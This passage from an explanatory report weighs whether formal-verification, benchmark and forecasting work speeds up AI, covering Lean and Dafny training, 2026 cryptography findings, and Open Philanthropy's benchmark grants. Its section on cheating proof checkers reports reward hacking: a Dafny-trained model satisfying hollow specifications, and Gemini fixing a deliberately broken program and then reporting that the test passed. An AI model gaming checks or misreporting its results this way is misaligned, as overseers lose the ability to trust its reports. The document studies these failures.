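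Hatfield-Dodds mainly criticized guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple's original plan. He argued that even small AI models are far too large to verify directly. He also thought the plan only moved the problem, because engineers would still have to show that the world model was accurate. One proposal would require proof that the DNA made by synthesis machines is harmless to people, which he thought would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

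He was more positive about using AI to write verified software, but said it was no substitute for making AI itself safe. He expected machine learning to keep outperforming explicit programs at some tasks, which would still carry risks.

Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be useful without being exact. For example, engineers can base a guarantee on a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without knowing the actual temperature. If a reading exceeded the limit, the backup controller in Dalrymple's plan could take over. She added that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least lets other people inspect them.

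Hatfield-Dodds called the plan "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He also objected that supporters talk about simple, closed systems when arguing that the method is feasible, but about powerful AI in general when arguing that it is important. Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone would write a cautious but useful model of human psychology, which would seem necessary to prove that an AI won't manipulate people.

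Most of this dispute is about controlling AI systems. The case for verified software is stronger, because engineers can state exactly what it means for a program never to read memory it shouldn't. Better proof skills will therefore mostly protect against faulty software.

Max von Hippel and a co-author criticised even that narrower hope in *Formal methods are not slopless*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. They warned that an AI asked to verify a complicated program may write a simpler one and verify that instead. They once gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately broken sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini fixed the program, tested the fixed version and reported that it had passed.

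They also pointed to attacks below the level of the code. In one called Rowhammer, a program reads the same part of a memory chip so often that bits change in neighbouring parts. A proof that treats memory as reliable doesn't cover this.

One reader replied that engineers could avoid some of these problems by writing their software in Lean from the start, which removes the need to translate it. Von Hippel and his co-author agreed, but expected most people to keep using Python and TypeScript. They are working on secure software with AI and formal methods, and think better ways of writing and checking specifications would help most.

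### Defenders and attackers

Proofs suit defenders because a defender has to stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. If engineers prove that no input can make a program overwrite its own memory, they have ruled out every attack of that kind, including ones nobody has thought of. An attacker has no similar use for a proof. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone can confirm a practical attack by running the code to see whether it recovers the secret key.

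But people also find bugs by trying to prove that there aren't any. When a proof fails, the failed step may point to an input that breaks the program. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes a serious bug in Lean's checker that was also in lean4lean, and says that Carneiro would have found it when he reached that part of the verification. An attacker could use the same process on any public code. Defenders can check new software first, but attackers can start on old software immediately, and its owners may take years to replace it.

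The defenders' advantage also depends on how much they verify. Suppose a system has 20 components, each with an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker in. The chance of at least one such flaw is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Proving ten components free of these flaws lowers the chance to about 40%, and proving 18 lowers it to about 10%. Attackers will look for the components that engineers left out. Dougherty therefore wants AI to do more security audits and cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in codes, so that engineers can tell which components most need proofs.

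The second premise is plausible for companies that can rewrite their software and deploy it quickly, but much weaker for a hospital with old equipment that nobody updates.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

A proof that a program implements an encryption method correctly doesn't show that the method is secure. For example, a cipher might move each letter forward by a secret number of places in the alphabet, so that a shift of 3 turns "cat" into "fdw". An engineer could prove that the program shifts every letter correctly and that decrypting a message always restores the original, but anyone could still read an encrypted message by trying the 25 possible shifts.

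On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, during tests of unreleased models, each company had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses are mathematical and have always been there, so a flawless, fully verified program that uses an affected method is as exposed as any other.

The companies told the US government first, and said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies now plan to switch to these standards themselves in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

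The findings show that AI models can help people attack cryptography, but they aren't evidence that training on formal proofs gave the models this ability. The companies withheld their methods and didn't discuss how the models had been trained. The models may have done all the important reasoning in ordinary language.

Better proof tools could also help with the response. Companies now have to write and install a lot of new cryptographic code quickly. Proofs can catch mistakes in that code, but they can't show that the new methods will resist the next mathematical discovery.

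Two earlier sets of results show more clearly how the same mathematical skill serves both attackers and defenders. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. Researchers could test the HAWK attack by running it against a weaker version of the scheme for a few hours. The AES result was a subtler improvement in speed, the kind of claim that a Lean proof can help confirm if an expert has checked the theorem's statement. So formal proof can help attackers, at least in research.

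In November, Anthropic shared results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum standards. According to Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the papers came with a Lean formalisation. One result was a new quantum attack on lattices with extra internal structure, which the current standards use for efficiency. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, calls the amount of computation the attack needs "galactic". Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards.

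Other results in the collection strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure, and Anthropic reported that it had found no better attack on them. The cryptographers took this as meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure. They also mention separate attacks on structured lattices that use a result from the theory of computation, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain problems must take to solve.

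Publishing a weakness helps defenders only if they can act before attackers do. Anthropic and OpenAI say they look for weaknesses early to give defenders time, and that other countries' labs could find the same ones. That is a good reason to do the research, but defenders don't choose when they have to start responding. An attacker can use a new method as soon as it works, while defenders have to replace software all over the world.

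### Training on proofs and getting better at other things

A good test of the third premise would be to train two copies of the same model with the same computing power, one on proofs in Lean or Dafny and the other on ordinary programming or maths. Researchers would then compare them on tasks that don't involve formal proof, such as fixing bugs, planning experiments or breaking into computers.

Tan's experiments come closest to half of this. Tan trained open models by reinforcement learning, with Dafny's verifier as the grader, and tested them on Dafny problems held back from training. Tan didn't test them outside Dafny, so the results can't show whether the models improved at anything else.

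Much of the improvement was narrow even within Dafny. In the last experiment, the share of the model's attempts that were unreadable because of a formatting error fell from about 70% to 1–2%. The share that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, but the share that passed verification rose only from 1–2% to about 10%. The model had mainly learned to write valid Dafny, which few people outside formal verification need. Training on bug fixes gave Meta's SWE-RL model some broader skill, but less than its raw scores suggested, and training on proofs may do the same.

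Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, offer indirect evidence. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, reached silver-medal standard with help from a separate geometry system. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took days. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard with general-purpose models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Tan notes that Harmonic's Aristotle also reached gold that year, using Lean.

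Labs therefore didn't need a formal prover to reach this level, which suggests that releasing proof tools wouldn't have helped them reach it much sooner. This doesn't rule out that practice with proofs improves general reasoning, since neither company has published all of its model's training data, which may have included formal proofs.

Proof skill can also be useful outside formal verification even if training on formal proofs doesn't improve a model's other abilities. Dougherty's newsletter describes Safe, a method that translates each step of a model's ordinary mathematical reasoning into Lean and tries to prove it. Its developers want to catch made-up steps, and report that it makes several models significantly better at maths. Like PRM800K's step labels, Safe is a safety technique that also raises performance, and it would work better with a stronger prover.

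A better prover would also speed up maths research, even if it were no better at anything except proofs. An AI lab that generates hundreds of possible theorems can't hire enough mathematicians to read every proof. If a model can translate the proofs into Lean, the lab can quickly discard those that fail and concentrate on the rest. The lab may also train its next model on the proofs that pass.

General improvements can have dangerous side effects as well. Tan cites Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown security flaws without special security training. Anthropic attributes this to improvements in the model's understanding of code, step-by-step reasoning and use of tools. If training on verified programs improves a model's understanding of code, it might also improve its hacking. Nobody has shown that it does, but supporting the third premise requires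 evidence that it doesn't, and there is hardly any evidence either way.

### How models cheat a proof checker

Tan's first training run used 618 Dafny programming problems to train Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The model received a reward of 1 for a program that passed verification and 0.1 for one that compiled but didn't pass. The grader rejected answers that changed the specification or told Dafny to skip the proof. The run appeared to succeed, as the average reward on 265 other problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

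Tan then read the model's answers to five of those problems. One was supposed to involve packing cowbells into boxes, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative. The model returned 0, which met that requirement, so Dafny accepted it. Another problem asked for the remaining area of a farm, and its specification included a function that calculated it. The model got the right answer by calling that function, without having to work it out. Five problems are too few to show how often this happened across the whole set.

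Tan used Claude Opus 4.5 to screen a larger collection of problems for weak, leaky or trivial specifications, and kept 1,149 problems. After training on these, the same kind of model averaged a reward of only 0.097 on new problems, though it had briefly reached 0.247. A later run with a bigger model, which could see Dafny's error messages and try up to four times, solved 31.1%. The bigger model and the extra attempts could account for much of that difference.

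Honest specifications made the training harder because the model rarely succeeded by chance. If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that a group of K independent attempts contains both a success and a failure is

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a model makes eight attempts at each proof with a 50% chance of success, more than 99% of the groups of attempts contain both successes and failures. With a 1% chance, fewer than 8% do, and the model learns almost nothing from the rest. A lab that wants to train on proofs therefore needs specifications that are sound and at the right level of difficulty.

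Proof checkers can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug, and an older version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it because of a different bug. Someone else reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. According to de Moura, an OpenAI researcher then used a security model to find several more bugs in Lean's checker, and nanoda caught all of them.

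Faults outside the checker can mislead people too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean handles text that made a nonsensical proof appear with ticks beside it. Ilunga's team found the bug with GPT-5.6.

Von Hippel and his co-author had warned about weaknesses like these. They noted that Agda, another proof system, had nine open and 74 closed reports under its label for proofs of false statements. Anyone who can prove one false statement can use it to prove anything. A commenter on their essay replied that proof checkers are still much closer to cheat-proof than other graders, and that developers could fix Lean's weaknesses if they made it a priority.

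Lean's developers did much of that work in 2026. Lean now comes with four extra checkers, and users can run a proof through all of them inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. Con-leche's own proof rules out programming mistakes in its checking, though compiler bugs could still affect it. To guard against those, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same method. Breitner says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

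The fourth premise is therefore well supported for checkers but poorly supported for specifications. A lab can run several checkers at once, but it has no automatic way to check whether a specification matches what people meant.

Dalrymple gave cheat-resistance as one of his reasons for offering ARIA's tools to labs, which also weakens the case that proof tools won't speed up AI. Con-leche checks Lean's entire maths library in about 100 seconds on eight threads, so it could also grade a model's proofs with little compute. Its developers built it to make proofs more trustworthy, but any lab can also use it for free to train models.

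### Dougherty's decision to hold back ideas

Dougherty wants to use formal methods to secure AI, and the newsletter exists to promote that work. But in the November–December 2025 issue, he decided to keep some of his ideas private.

Dougherty was discussing Logical Intelligence, a company that wants AI to build programs by searching through possible structures, rather than by writing code as text the way a language model does. He didn't expect much from this approach until someone found a way to make it benefit from huge amounts of computing power, as language models do. He had some loose ideas about how to do that, but wouldn't publish them because "I'm unconvinced the d/acc case is actually the majority of the mass". He was referring to defensive acceleration, a form of differential development, and doubted that most of the effect would be defensive. He also didn't think AI safety researchers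 or society were ready for such a powerful way of writing programs.

In the same issue, he shared several new benchmarks for verified code and asked readers to try Aristotle on another. The difference makes sense because a benchmark of Dafny problems mostly helps people measure or train one skill, while a much better way of generating programs would help anyone who writes software, including attackers. Such a method would also be harder for a lab to buy than another few thousand tasks.

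His ideas were only loose, and companies were already working on the problem, so keeping quiet probably caused little delay and did little harm to defenders. Other people can't check his judgement about the danger unless he publishes the ideas.

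## Open Philanthropy's funding of benchmarks for AI agents

Dougherty had to judge only his own ideas, whereas a funder has to judge other people's projects, usually before anyone has built them. In 2023, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) wanted to spend millions of dollars on benchmarks for AI agents. It expected the benchmarks to speed up AI somewhat, so it asked other people in the field whether it should go ahead, and published the results.

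### The 2023 call

In 2023, some experts thought AI agents would outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to 20 years, while others expected progress to stall. The benchmarks of the time couldn't settle the question. Most consisted of self-contained questions, some used games, and most of the rest used small chores such as cancelling an order on a website. In its November call for proposals, Coefficient Giving pointed out that even perfect performance on such chores wouldn't show how close an agent was to doing more consequential work.

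Open Philanthropy cited a forecasting tournament from late 2022 in support of this. The most worried third of the participants gave a median 7.5% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the least worried third gave 0.01%. But both groups expected the best score on MATH in 2030 to be about 87%, so that score couldn't show which group was right. A follow-up study asked whether METR or a similar project would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The worried group's median was 28.3%, and the less worried group's was 1%.

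Bayes' rule shows why that difference matters. Suppose an official thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right. If the project does reach that conclusion, the chance that the worried group is right becomes

0.283 / (0.283 + 0.01) ≈ 97%

If it hasn't happened by the end of 2030, the chance falls only to 0.717 / (0.717 + 0.99), or about 42%. It is only mildly reassuring when no model passes a hard test like this, though a pass can be very persuasive.

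Open Philanthropy therefore asked for tasks from real jobs, the hardest of which should take an expert at least a few hours. It also wanted scores to rise gradually, for example through partial credit, to give some warning before a model could do the hardest tasks. To get these features, it would accept benchmarks that were expensive to run, needed human graders, gave different results on different runs or had only ten or twenty tasks.

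Those concessions would also make a benchmark poorly suited to training, which needs many tasks and quick, automatic grading. Partial credit would make it more useful for training, because it gives a model something to learn from even when every attempt fails. But Open Philanthropy chose these features to improve the measurement, and applicants were free to build a benchmark that was easier to train on.

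Open Philanthropy's main rule against speeding up AI was not to fund projects aimed mostly at building better agents. Grantees could still improve an agent along the way, since a benchmark needs a fair baseline. The slides for a webinar about the call, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, also mention keeping some benchmarks unreleased as a precaution. The presenter personally thought that most benchmarks would do more good than harm, by helping people agree on what AI could do and govern it better.

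By July 2024, Open Philanthropy had awarded $25 million and closed the call. At least four grants paid for tests of hacking: $2,937,000 for the *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*, $2,077,350 for the *New York University LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, $800,000 for the *University of Illinois Foundation LLM Hacking Benchmarks* and $400,000 for the *Straumli LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*. Another $863,143 went to the *Princeton University AI R&D Benchmark*, a test of AI research.

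Three more grants paid for tests of skills that companies were eager to sell. They were $1,045,620 for the *Princeton University Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*, $739,866 for the *University of California Berkeley Software Engineering Benchmark* and $547,452 for the *Carnegie Mellon University Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks*, which covers the online work of engineers, managers and accountants. Together they make up about a quarter of the eight grants' $9.4 million total.

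### Cotra's survey

Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, expected it to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits would outweigh the harm. She was worried about the problem Sandberg described, in which a harmful project goes ahead because one person out of many misjudges it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. To guard against it, she consulted other people first and reported their answers in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* (2023). (An RFP is a request for proposals.)

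Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. She tried to include people from the main sectors and schools of thought, including academia, AI companies, policy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI. Her email gave her own view and linked to two documents, a page on the risks and benefits and a four-page description of the projects she hoped to fund. Thirty people answered.

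The survey had three questions with fixed answers and two boxes for comments. The first asked for people's instinct about the call, before they thought deeply or deferred to anyone else. Sixteen liked the idea, 11 felt torn, and the other three either disliked it or had no strong instinct. The second asked how independent their views on sharing information about AI capabilities were, from 1 (almost entirely deferring to others) to 5. Twenty-five chose 4 or 5.

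The main question was whether the call would be positive or negative overall, ignoring anything better that Open Philanthropy could do with the same resources. Eleven people said "positive", 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, one leaned negative and nobody said "negative".

Answering "positive" meant that someone was about as confident as they ever get on disputed questions of AI strategy. A person who rarely goes above 55% on such questions could therefore choose it with only 55% confidence.

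Eight people let Cotra publish their answers under their names:

| Respondent | First instinct | Independence | Overall view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | torn | 4 | lean positive |
| Buck Shlegeris | liked it | 3 | lean positive |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | liked it | 5 | positive |
| Evan Hubinger | liked it | 4 | lean positive |
| Jonathan Uesato | liked it | 5 | positive |
| Michael Aird | torn | 3 | lean positive |
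| Nate Soares | torn | 5 | no idea |
| Oliver Habryka | torn | 5 | lean positive |

Kokotajlo gave a firm answer but thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time. Uesato was even more confident about dangerous-capability evaluations, partly because they are less closely tied to improving AI in general. Habryka, who had argued that ChatGPT sped up AI, said his answer depended on how much research on leading agents the money would pay for. He thought spending $5 million to train advanced models on many game environments would be bad, but training runs costing less than about $1 million were probably fine.

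Soares had the most basic doubt, which was that evaluations might give people a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do when a test found dangerous capabilities. He preferred that people put hard limits on AI capabilities now. He thought evaluations could help enforce such limits, but didn't expect people to use them that way.

Cotra published the results on 10 November 2023, emphasising that 29 of the 30 respondents would not have voted to stop the call. Open Philanthropy went ahead with the call, in which it acknowledged that benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI, said that the benefits outweighed the risks and linked to the survey.

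The main result would hold even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the call, because only 18 of the 47 would then have been against it. The choice of people is a bigger problem. One commenter objected that Cotra had picked the respondents herself, had a lot of influence over funding in their field, and began her email by saying she wanted to launch the call. The survey wasn't anonymous either. One respondent was Paul Christiano, Cotra's husband, who ran the organisation that METR was then part of, so Cotra barred METR from applying.

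Asking many people protects against the unilateralist's curse only if they make different mistakes. Cotra's respondents had read the same summary of the arguments, and many had probably discussed the question with each other for years. They also judged the programme as a whole, so their answers don't show what they would have thought of a particular grant, such as one for a software engineering benchmark.

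### The Princeton grant

Open Philanthropy made the Princeton software engineering grant in May 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*. Karthik Narasimhan, one of the researchers behind SWE-bench, led the project. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that Narasimhan described his goal as building intelligent agents. The critic also objected to the Carnegie Mellon grant because its leader, Graham Neubig, had co-founded a company developing an open-source programming agent. The critic said both grants gave money meant to reduce the risks of AI to people who made it more capable.

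One commenter replied that a funder can reasonably pay for the useful part of someone's work even if the rest is harmful. The commenter thought this was particularly true when the useful part is a benchmark, since anyone can check whether the researchers delivered it. In the commenter's view, the grant would speed developers up very little, because they would have targeted some other benchmark without it, and the public would learn something it wouldn't have learned otherwise. This is right only if the benchmark is much better than its likely substitutes at informing the public but not much better at guiding developers. That is possible if the substitutes are too easy to reveal much about risk.

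The same commenter thought the grants looked expensive and was mildly sceptical of them because projects like these often prove underwhelming. The critic had compared the grants with a job at Epoch AI that offered about $100,000 for six months' work leading a maths benchmark.

Neither side discussed training data, but some of Open Philanthropy's money helped pay for it. In *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a benchmark of bugs in visual software, researchers at Stanford and Princeton thank Open Philanthropy for funding. So do Yang and colleagues, who made the SWE-smith training tasks, though they don't say which grant they used. They also thank Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm.

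The connection is clearer at Berkeley, where Open Philanthropy funded a benchmark that would use a framework called Repository2Environment, or R2E. Jain and colleagues credit "the R2E OpenPhilanthropy grant" with supporting R2E-Gym, which they present as an environment for training programming agents. The 2023 call required each project to produce a benchmark but didn't prohibit grantees from using the same tools to make training data.

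This probably sped up the leading companies very little, though academics and small companies probably gained more. *SWE-Gym* had already released a smaller set of training tasks, and *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* later compared that set with SWE-smith by training the same model on attempts at each. The model trained on SWE-smith did slightly worse, even though SWE-smith has far more tasks. Developers without SWE-smith therefore had a good substitute, at least for training by imitation. The US National Science Foundation also supported both SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, so the researchers might have built them without Open Philanthropy, perhaps more slowly.

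### Are public tests worth the cost?

Dougherty has also criticized funders' enthusiasm for evaluations more broadly. He argued that everyone likes to see scores rise, so every new benchmark with room for improvement encourages AI companies to do better on it. He thought a benchmark would have to help defenders much more than attackers to make up for this. He also warned against asking philanthropists for what the market already provides, because a funder who pays for a test that AI companies would have made anyway is doing their work for them.

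A defender in *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise, arguing that if the companies already have good tests of their own, a public one gives them little but lets everyone else see how fast AI is improving. If that is the purpose, a funder could pay an independent group to test models and publish the scores while keeping the tasks private.

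Other defenders in the same discussion said that governments need tests to write rules. An official who doubts that AI will matter much might still agree to a rule that takes effect only if a model passes a certain test. One defender suggested asking politicians in advance which result would change their minds. Another thought politicians would be bad at predicting this.

But a test that convinces doubtful politicians may also convince doubtful investors. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay by someone who wrote a task for METR, argues that this has happened with METR's time horizon graph. In January 2026, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia picked the performance of agents on long tasks as the one exponential curve to bet on, and cited METR's measurements. The essay also compares the graph to Moore's law, the prediction that chips would improve at a steady rate, which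 chip companies came to treat as a schedule to meet.

One reader replied that METR published the graph in March 2025, so it couldn't have caused the progress that came before. This is a good answer to the comparison with Moore's law for the early part of the trend, but it doesn't rule out an effect on investment since then. The Sequoia article shows that investors used the graph, though they could also see that the products were selling.

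The benefits of benchmarks depend on whether anyone acts on the results. In February 2026, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asked in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* whether benchmarks could be expected to do more good than harm. Michael Dickens replied that the people with real power ignore them. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI had released their latest models despite finding that the models might cross thresholds for helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Nick Laing thought no test result would ever cause alarm, and that only a disaster or an obvious leap in AI capabilities would affect the general public.

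The British and American AI safety institutes ran two benchmarks funded through the 2023 call, LAB-Bench and Cybench, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before those models were released, according to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play* (2025). This shows that officials wanted the information, but not that it changed any decision.

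Both sides could agree on more if they considered each test separately and asked what would happen if developers raised the score. One commenter on Dougherty's post had written eight tests and sorted them this way. Raising scores on a game that rewards deceiving other players would probably be harmful, and raising them on word puzzles would make models somewhat more capable. But everyone would benefit if models made up fewer facts or became harder to fool with disinformation.

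Tests of automated AI research are the hardest case by this standard, and they are also among the tests that governments most need. In another discussion, a defender of benchmarks wasn't worried that mainstream developers would try to raise their scores on bioterrorism tests, but admitted that tests of automated research were "much dicier".

### The 2025 call

Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that she was "pretty happy" with how the 2023 call had turned out. In early 2025, other Open Philanthropy staff launched a new call covering benchmarks, research on how to evaluate AI, and ways to give outside evaluators access to companies' models.

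In 2023, Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether agents could replace people in common professions. Its new rules were stricter and required each benchmark to measure something directly relevant to a global catastrophe, such as hacking, evading human control or doing AI research. Open Philanthropy preferred tests of specific dangers to tests of general skills, and said that a test of hacking was better than a test of general coding ability. The Princeton software engineering benchmark would have been a weaker candidate under these rules.

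Tasks also had to be harder. They would probably need to challenge world-class experts and take them days or more, because models were improving so quickly. The call gave the rapid rise in FrontierMath scores as an example.

Applicants also had to follow good scientific practice. For example, Open Philanthropy wanted them to keep a representative set of tasks private and compare models' scores on the public and private tasks. This comparison would help reveal contamination, but developers could still train on everything the researchers published.

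Some of the optional features would make that training easier as well as improve the measurement. Open Philanthropy liked detailed scores rather than just a pass or fail, and tasks that gave an agent feedback from automatic graders as it worked. It also encouraged researchers to use Inspect, a free evaluation tool from the UK AI Safety Institute, so that other people could run the tests easily.

The 2025 call has no passage like the one from 2023 that weighed acceleration against the benefits. It does invite proposals for guidance on several subjects, including "avoiding turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets". Open Philanthropy was offering to fund work on how to prevent this problem, but it didn't require the people building benchmarks to have a plan for it. The narrower focus on dangerous skills reduces the risk for most topics, because fewer companies want to sell those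 skills, but it doesn't help with AI research, which came first on the funder's list.

### Forecasting and sound reasoning

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026, discusses the risk more directly. The funder wanted AI systems that make better predictions, check facts or find flaws in arguments, so that governments and companies would make fewer catastrophic mistakes. It planned to spend about $8–10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Later that month it announced it was closing its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned.

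Coefficient Giving said it had seriously considered that the projects might speed up AI by producing useful training data or by encouraging developers to chase benchmark scores. It went ahead because the grants were fairly small, they would pay for particular uses of AI rather than basic improvements to models, and the tools should make models more transparent, more truthful and better at judging how confident to be. It also said it had tried to exclude work that would encourage agentic or deceptive abilities.

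Only the first of these reasons depends on the size of the grants, and it is the weakest. A small budget limits how much computing power a project can buy, which is why Habryka distinguished a $1 million training run from a $5 million one. But a small budget doesn't limit the effect of a dataset or method that anyone can copy. The SWE-smith tasks, for example, cost very little to make.

The other reasons would apply to a programme of any size, though they fit some projects better than others. A fact-checking app is clearly a particular use of AI. But Coefficient Giving also offered to fund ways to automatically generate forecasting questions for training AI models, and it had named this kind of training data as a risk. Predicting elections or wars requires a model to gather evidence and reason about it, so training on forecasting might improve other skills too. A model that could better judge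 how confident to be would also be more useful to customers. OpenAI similarly hoped that process supervision would make models both safer and more capable.

Coefficient Giving even hoped that publishing results would lead companies to compete to raise some of the scores, such as those for truthfulness and consistency. It argued that companies would fix the most embarrassing errors anyway but had little reason to fix subtler ones, and might even profit from a model that mildly flatters its users. This argument answers Dougherty's point about paying for what capitalism provides for free, and it doesn't depend on how much the funder spends.

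The same defence doesn't work for the agent benchmarks. Companies already had strong commercial reasons to build better agents, and the 2023 and 2025 calls were specifically for tests of agents, the kind of ability that the forecasting call was meant to avoid encouraging. The case for those benchmarks therefore depends on Cotra's original argument that better information is worth some acceleration. That argument could justify a much larger programme, but only if governments or companies act on what they learn.

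## How researchers and labs judge a release

The people who build a test or a dataset have to decide whether to publish it, and in what form. Some researchers have proposed ways to estimate in advance whether safety work will also make AI more capable. In practice, labs and evaluators rely more on keeping part of their work private.

### Capabilities externalities and the risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, pointed out that a researcher can raise a safety score either by improving the property it is meant to measure or by making the whole model better, which raises the safety score along with everything else. They called the resulting gain in general ability a "capabilities externality".

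Their main example is anomaly detection, in which a model has to notice that an input is unlike anything it saw in training. Models that classify ordinary photos more accurately also tend to be better at this. A researcher can therefore report progress on anomaly detection just by training a more accurate model, even though the model is no safer than expected for its accuracy.

Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point of accuracy comes with half a point of anomaly detection. A method that adds four points of accuracy and two of detection only matches that trend, while one that adds one point of accuracy and five of detection beats it by 4.5 points. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to aim for the second kind of result, which they describe as improving the "safety-capabilities ratio", though they give no formula for it. They advise more cautious researchers to look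 for methods that leave general ability unchanged.

By this standard, RLHF is doubtful safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Anthropic's 2022 paper that introduced HH-RLHF as an example of training on people's preferences across many tasks. People prefer smarter models, so this training can make a model more capable in general. Truthfulness is a mixed case because it combines accuracy, honesty and calibration (having the right amount of confidence), and improving accuracy is ordinary capabilities research.

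Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected safety problems don't require them, and that the rest of the field will improve capabilities anyway. The second point undercuts their own position, because if those improvements will happen anyway, a safety paper that brings them about slightly sooner does little harm.

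A release with a good ratio can also leave too little time for some safety research. Suppose a safety project will take ten years because each step depends on the one before, and dangerous AI is 11 years away. A release that doubles the amount of other safety research but brings dangerous AI forward by two years might have an excellent ratio, but the ten-year project would finish a year too late.

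To make researchers think about these effects, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a sheet of 15 questions that a safety paper could carry. The first eight ask how the work would reduce the risk of a catastrophe and whether the results are likely to hold up. The next six are about capabilities. One asks the authors to describe a way in which their work could speed up AI. Four are boxes to tick:

- The work advances tasks that capabilities researchers already study.
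- It helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning or following instructions.
- In people, the skill goes with general cognitive ability or education.
- The work improves safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities.

The last question leaves room for anything else.

If filled in honestly, a sheet for SWE-bench Verified or PRM800K would probably have had all four boxes ticked, flagging both before developers started using them. The sheet would also flag many tests that governments need, such as tests of how well models do AI research. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer is decisive, so authors still have to make the difficult judgment themselves.

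They filled in sheets for five existing papers, including their own on Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with labels marking immoral actions. They noted that the games overlapped with an existing collection and so gave developers few new environments for training more capable agents. They also disclosed that they had modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 faster. They left the box about general goals unticked because the change was minor and other tools already did much the same. That seems fair, but a less scrupulous team could use the same reasoning to excuse almost anything. The sheet also has no question about how soon someone else would have published similar work, although their answers about Jiminy Cricket depend on that.

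### Measuring the link with capability

Two years later, Hendrycks and a larger team tried to replace such judgements with a measurement. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) is named for the practice of presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety, and the team wanted to know which safety tests make this easy.

They first put many models' scores on ordinary ability tests in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They standardised each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a test with widely spread scores wouldn't count for more than the others. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. A model's value on this combination, the first principal component, is its capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability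 score and by safety score and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

The table below illustrates the method with five invented models and two ability tests, maths and reading. Ren and colleagues reverse the scores on tests of dangerous knowledge so that a higher safety score always means a safer model. For example, Model D answers 70% of the weapons questions correctly, so its safety score is 30.

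| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks | Lack of dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | −2.0 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 55 | −1.0 | 42 | 80 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 65 | 0.5 | 38 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 1.5 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| E | 60 | 60 | 1.0 | 55 | 50 | 40 |
| Rank correlation with capability | | | | 0.9 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

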